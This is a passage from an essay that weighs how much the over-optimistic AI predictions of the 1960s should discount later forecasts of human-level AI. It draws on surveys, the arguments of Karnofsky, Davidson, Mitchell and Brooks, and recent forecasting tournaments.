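Forecasts from before and after 2000, however, look much alike. The share predicting AI within a given number of years differs between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance. This is weak evidence about long-run trends, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

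If people keep predicting that a technology is the same number of years away as time passes, they may not be responding to evidence at all. Muehlhauser suggested this could happen because someone with no idea when a technology will arrive may feel that ten years is the soonest reasonable answer and that anything beyond fifty sounds overconfident. He estimated by eye, from a chart of forecasts and surveys, that the median predicted date for AI had moved later by about one year per calendar year. He proposed checking whether old forecasts of other technologies, such as space flight and self-driving cars, had followed the same pattern.

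But a constant wait can also be reasonable, as AI Impacts pointed out. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before. Their median wait is about 30 years. If twenty years pass without AI, their median wait is still about 30 years, and they have made no mistake in reasoning. Their assumption of a constant yearly chance might be a poor one, but the unchanging forecast doesn't prove that it is.

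### The 1972 survey

The best evidence against widespread early over-optimism is a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists that Muehlhauser cites but that is outside the collection. Donald Michie, who directed a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, published the results. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* left it unclear whether he had also run the poll. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found from archives that he had, and that he had first tried the questions on a small group of researchers at a meeting on Lake Como that June.

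Sotala, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, lists how many people chose each answer when asked about AI at the level of an adult human. The counts add up to 63, the figure AI Impacts uses.

| Expected wait | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 16 | 25% |
| 50 years | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 26 | 41% |

Muehlhauser gives the last share as 42%, a point too high, which makes no difference to the argument.

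The median answer was fifty years. AI Impacts compared this with ten surveys taken since 2005 and found that only two had a longer median wait, while waits of twenty to forty years were common. Grace (2015) concluded in *Michie and overoptimism* that AI researchers had moved fairly quickly from their early optimism to something like present-day views, rather than simply saying "twenty years" every year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop.

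The comparison is weaker than it looks because Michie offered no option between 20 and 50 years. Respondents who expected AI in 35 years might have rounded up to 50, so the true median could have been close to that of later surveys. The surveys also asked about different milestones. One later survey asked about passing the Turing test, and another asked when AI would surpass human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists the wording of each question.

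The survey's coarse answer options can't explain why 26 people chose more than fifty years, and they don't remove the contrast with the six early statements. Even if everyone who answered "50 years" had meant less than 30, there would be only about a 4% chance that six people picked at random from the survey all expected AI within 30 years.

Timing may explain part of this difference. By 1972 researchers had seen several short-term predictions fail, so the survey can't show what they would have said in 1960. But it suggests that many had become cautious before Lighthill's report, which supports Muehlhauser's account of the retreat.

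### Why surveys give later dates

The people who publish predictions may also differ from those who answer surveys. AI Impacts gives several reasons in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, including that people tend to publish surprising views and that someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about its dangers than someone who expects it in a hundred.

A collection of old forecasts can leave out people who expected AI to take a long time, because some of them never wrote that down. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will include it in their books. The others may not mention it, so someone collecting predictions from the books may find only the early dates.

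A survey reduces these problems because people usually agree to take part before seeing the question, and answering takes little effort. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements from similar groups, about half the surveys gave later dates and the rest gave roughly the same ones. It estimated the typical difference at less than a decade. The groups were small and hard to match, and AI Impacts counted Kruel's interviews as both a survey and public statements.

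Surveys of AI researchers also have a selection bias that anonymity can't fix, because people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to choose it as a career. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this shifts forecasts by decades. In the MIRI dataset, the median date forecast by AGI researchers since 2000 is 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. The gap is consistent with selection bias, but the AGI researchers might also know more about the problem.

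### The trouble with scoring old forecasts

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined how well people forecast ten or more years ahead on many subjects. He found a few large studies of past accuracy and commissioned a new one from a team that had done one of them, but reported that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of this. Most of his reasons also limit what the 2016 review could show.

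Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer might count, and so might a program that only did well on IQ tests. Simon's claim about machines doing any work that a man can do is similarly vague.

Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the researchers had to estimate the actual number from figures for other years. This is less of a problem for HLMI forecasts, since everyone agrees that HLMI didn't exist in 1980.

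Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Someone who was right half the time was overconfident if they claimed 90% confidence, but not if they claimed 50%. Good's 1965 statement that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" by the end of the century is unusually clear, but its failure barely counts against him because he could have meant 51%. Simon and Minsky gave no probabilities for their best-known predictions, which failed, so we can't tell exactly how overconfident they were.

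A fair score would also account for how hard each question was. Muehlhauser wanted to compare forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending a past trend or polling educated people at the time, but he rarely could. It is hard to say what a simple method would have predicted for HLMI in 1960, when there were no similar machines from which to draw a trend. A bad forecast might therefore reflect poor judgement or just a very hard question.

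Forecasters usually had little incentive to be accurate, because hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts later. And because these exercises weren't run as experiments, Muehlhauser couldn't tell which methods or habits had made forecasts better or worse. The review likewise can't establish why forecasts failed. Simon may have gone wrong because he misunderstood chess, because he was promoting his own field, or because he trusted early successes too much, and each explanation would apply to different forecasters today.

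It was also unclear how far results from one group of forecasters applied to another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts avoided most of the other problems, but when he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. His experts probably had no training in matching their confidence to their accuracy, while many Open Philanthropy staff did. Muehlhauser's solution was for the organisation to keep making long-range forecasts with probabilities, so it could eventually check its own record.

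## How far should past over-optimism discount later forecasts?

Open Philanthropy used Muehlhauser's findings almost as soon as he had written them up. In May 2016 the organisation was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, published a forecast that helped to justify this. In *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Transformative AI means AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is broader than HLMI because AI could cause such a change by speeding up science while still being unable to do most jobs.

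Karnofsky considered expert surveys and trends in computing power, but gave more weight to long discussions with three young AI researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three colleagues, they were drawing up a list of the core problems AI had yet to solve. The list wasn't clearly long, and nothing on it clearly needed decades of trial and error. Their combined views pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

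The 1960s are a reason to be wary of this kind of evidence, since Simon and Minsky were also leading researchers who thought the remaining problems looked manageable. Karnofsky had heard the objection that such "false alarms" were reason to heavily discount what today's researchers say. He agreed that researchers are probably too enthusiastic about their own field, and that this justifies some discount. That would be true even if AI had no history of false alarms, because optimists are more likely to join the field.

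But he thought the history gave little additional reason for distrust. Citing Muehlhauser's work, he said researchers had overestimated the pace of progress during at least one period, but he saw little evidence that they had done so after the mid-1970s. He didn't say how large the discount for enthusiasm should be.

### Why the number of false alarms matters

It matters whether there was one false alarm or several, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI forecasters are unreliable and their forecasts are right 5% of the time, and a 50% chance that they are informative and their forecasts are right 40% of the time. Before anyone has seen their record, the chance that their next forecast is right is the average of 5% and 40%, or 22.5%.

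Now suppose one wave of forecasts fails. Unreliable forecasters fail 95% of the time and informative ones 60% of the time, so the chance that these forecasters are informative falls from 50% to 60/(60 + 95), or about 39%. The chance that their next forecast is right falls to 18.5%.

| Independent failed waves | Chance that forecasters are informative | Chance that their next forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
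| 0 | 50% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 39% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 29% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 12.0% |

One failure lowers trust by less than a fifth, while three lower it by almost half, so it matters whether the 1980s boom was a second failure of HLMI forecasts or, as Muehlhauser believed, mostly a failure of commercial software. Failures also count separately only if they are independent. If the same few people fail three times because of the same mistaken idea, that is closer to one failure than to three.

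The example also fits Karnofsky's view that most of the discount should come from something other than the record of past forecasts. Even before any forecast has failed, trust is only 22.5%, because the starting assumption is that forecasters may well be unreliable.

Karnofsky thought there was a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the early forecasts at the time. This concession is a bigger problem for his position than the number of false alarms. If careful outsiders would have found the wrong experts convincing in 1960, the fact that they found Amodei and his colleagues convincing in 2016 is weaker evidence that this group was right. Muehlhauser was more hopeful, at least about what he would have concluded after a week or more of study.

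Karnofsky accepted the risk of being wrong because Open Philanthropy was willing to back projects that would probably fail, provided the possible benefits were large enough. He was highly confident that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 1%, and said AI would probably have remained a focus area even if he had not believed the chance was as high as 10%. Steeply discounting his forecast might therefore have made AI a lower priority for him, but still a priority.

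### Counting years instead of forecasts

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, avoided the question of whether to trust forecasters. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual updates on how much effort was going into AI research and whether anyone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then calculated the probability this person should assign to AGI arriving by the end of 2036, a date he chose for comparison with Karnofsky's forecast.

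Davidson started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at first that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Davidson counted 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, so the chance of failure in the next year was 65/66. The chance of 16 more failures in a row was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/81, or about 20%.

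But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is more optimistic than even Simon was. Davidson therefore chose a lower chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then after n years without success the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). Starting from 1/100 gives about a 9% chance (16/179) of AGI by 2036.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within 16 years, judged in 1956 | Chance by 2036, after 64 failed years |
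|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The last two columns show that decades of failure to build AGI count heavily against the view of someone who expected it almost immediately, but barely change the forecast of someone who always thought it would take centuries. Davidson concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI arriving by 2036, and that a probability below about 5% would have to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI was very hard to build.

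His central estimate was about 8%, and other assumptions he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. The 8% is double the table's 4% for a first-year chance of 1/300, and the 18% is double its 9% for 1/100. His figures are higher partly because he also counted increases in the number of researchers and in computing power as trials, and both were growing quickly.

He chose the first-year chance by looking at other ambitious technologies and inventions that had transformed work. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report, points out that the method relies very heavily on this choice and that his selection of comparisons was subjective. He also had to choose how quickly failures lower the estimate. In the version above, 100 failures reduce a chance of 1/100 to 1/200, but under another setting they reduce it only to 1/110.

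Davidson listed several weaknesses in the method. It assumes the same chance of success in every trial, and its answer may not change when the definition of AGI changes slightly. It also leaves out evidence about how close AI is to the goal. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the same omission could make them too low, since the person in isolation would know nothing about what AI had learned to do. Davidson thanked Muehlhauser for comments, but the calculation does not use the record of past forecasts.

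### The case for a larger discount

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the history deserves more weight than Karnofsky gave it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell 2021) describes a repeating cycle in which apparent breakthroughs lead to confident predictions and heavy investment, then progress stalls and the money disappears. She counts the 1980s as a full second round. In her account, the hopes of that decade included general AI, funded by the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative, and a revival of neural networks. When she received her PhD in 1990, someone advised her not to put "artificial intelligence" on her job applications.

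She also quotes a 1961 prediction by Claude Shannon, whom Muehlhauser treated as one of the more cautious voices of the period. Shannon confidently expected that within 10 or 15 years laboratories would produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". If even Shannon said this, early optimism may have been more widespread than the review suggests.

In the invented example, a second failed wave lowers trust only from 18.5% to 15%. But Mitchell's argument doesn't depend mainly on the number of waves. She thinks people keep making the same four mistakes:

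- They treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence.
- They assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines, and that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines.
- They describe programs and tests in human terms, such as "reading comprehension", and then believe the description.
- They assume that intelligence can exist without a body or emotions.

If today's forecasters are making the mistakes that misled Simon and Minsky, then even a single failed wave is good evidence against them.

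In 2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions among the promised technologies that had turned out to be much harder than expected, but ChatGPT appeared the following year. Similar systems now also write software and prove theorems, which makes it harder to dismiss each success as narrow. Her point about easy and hard tasks has held up well. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, but robots still struggle to work in ordinary homes.

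Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since January 1976, makes a similar case from experience. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that he had seen many cycles of hype and collapse and that the current one was "the craziest". In every cycle, he says, people assumed that the newest technology would provide all the abilities anyone could want. He entered the field after the early optimism had faded, so the cycles he remembers all came after the one clear wave Muehlhauser identified. But he is writing about AI and robotics in general, including self-driving cars and humanoid robots, not specifically about forecasts of HLMI.

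Brooks has also tested his scepticism publicly, by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018 and scoring them every year since. Many readers thought the predictions were pessimistic, but he now considers them slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he marked that prediction correct in mid-2026, 18 months early, because he was so sure that no such robots would arrive before 2028.

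Most of his predictions take this "no earlier than" form, so each would fail if the technology came early. That makes them a fair test of whether he was too pessimistic, but they can't show how late a technology will be. His best results also concern machines that must move around in the physical world. He did predict that some big new idea in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, but he didn't foresee that it would be large language models.

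### How forecasts have done since 2016

There are now enough short-term AI forecasts to check their accuracy. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set from the forecasting site Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the overestimates have little bearing on AI, because the computing questions were mostly about supercomputers used for other purposes.

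A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results. On four questions about AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

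The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed only 0.01 million. So these forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. Four AI questions are also a small sample, especially since one burst of progress could explain all four misses.

The most recent scoring of AI forecasts is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a writer who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, compared predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics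 test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% a year before that and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who had been slightly too optimistic. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. He also cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. But the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

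Sceptics have mixed records too. Gary Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. But Todd notes that Marcus had dismissed a July 2025 forecast of progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", and that this progress then happened.

Forecasts of human-level AI have moved earlier as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now give central dates in the 2030s. In a large survey of experts, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. In 2015, by contrast, Muehlhauser estimated that the typical forecast was moving later by about a year every year.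 The newer forecasts may have other flaws, but the forecasters are not just repeating that AI is a fixed number of years away.

The over-optimistic forecasts of the 1960s still matter despite this. Simon and Minsky were wrong about human-level AI decades ahead, while recent forecasters were mostly wrong about test scores and revenue a few years ahead. Someone could be good at one kind of forecast and bad at the other. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on its short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks. Company heads, who had the most reason to be enthusiastic, also still erred on the optimistic side, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument.

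The recent record shows that automatically pushing back every AI forecast is a mistake. Anyone who had delayed the superforecasters' 2022 estimates further, on the grounds that people always over-hype AI, would have made them worse. In the invented example, a forecast that turns out too late is another wrong forecast, so it lowers trust in the forecaster but gives no reason to expect AI later. If forecasters have made large errors in both directions, it is sensible to use a wider range of dates and to apply a discount for enthusiasm only to people who are likely to be enthusiasts.

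### Muehlhauser's own forecast

Muehlhauser called his own 70% range of about 10 to 120 years unstable, and said that on another day he might have answered 15 to 90. Counting from October 2015, the wider range runs from 2025 to 2135. Making both ends five years later to allow for hype would have made little practical difference.

He also predicted confidently that HLMI would not arrive within ten years, based partly on a gut estimate of the shortest route to it from the AI of the time. He was right, because in October 2025 no machine could do 95% of human occupations, many of which need skilled hands. But the prediction doesn't quite fit his range. If he had split the remaining 30% equally between shorter and longer waits, HLMI would have had a 15% chance of arriving within ten years. He presumably thought a very long wait was more likely than a very short one.

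Muehlhauser doubted that arguments about the past had much influence on anyone's forecast. He had sometimes changed people's minds about how much old, failed predictions mattered, but their overall timelines rarely moved. He suspected that their estimates had never come from the reasons they had been discussing, and said the same might be true of his own.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend less on technical facts than on broader beliefs about history, such as whether technological progress keeps accelerating or levels off. Someone who believes it accelerates can see the failures of the 1960s as a slow start, while someone who expects it to level off can see them as the first of many disappointments. Both could accept everything in Muehlhauser's review and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will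 arrive.
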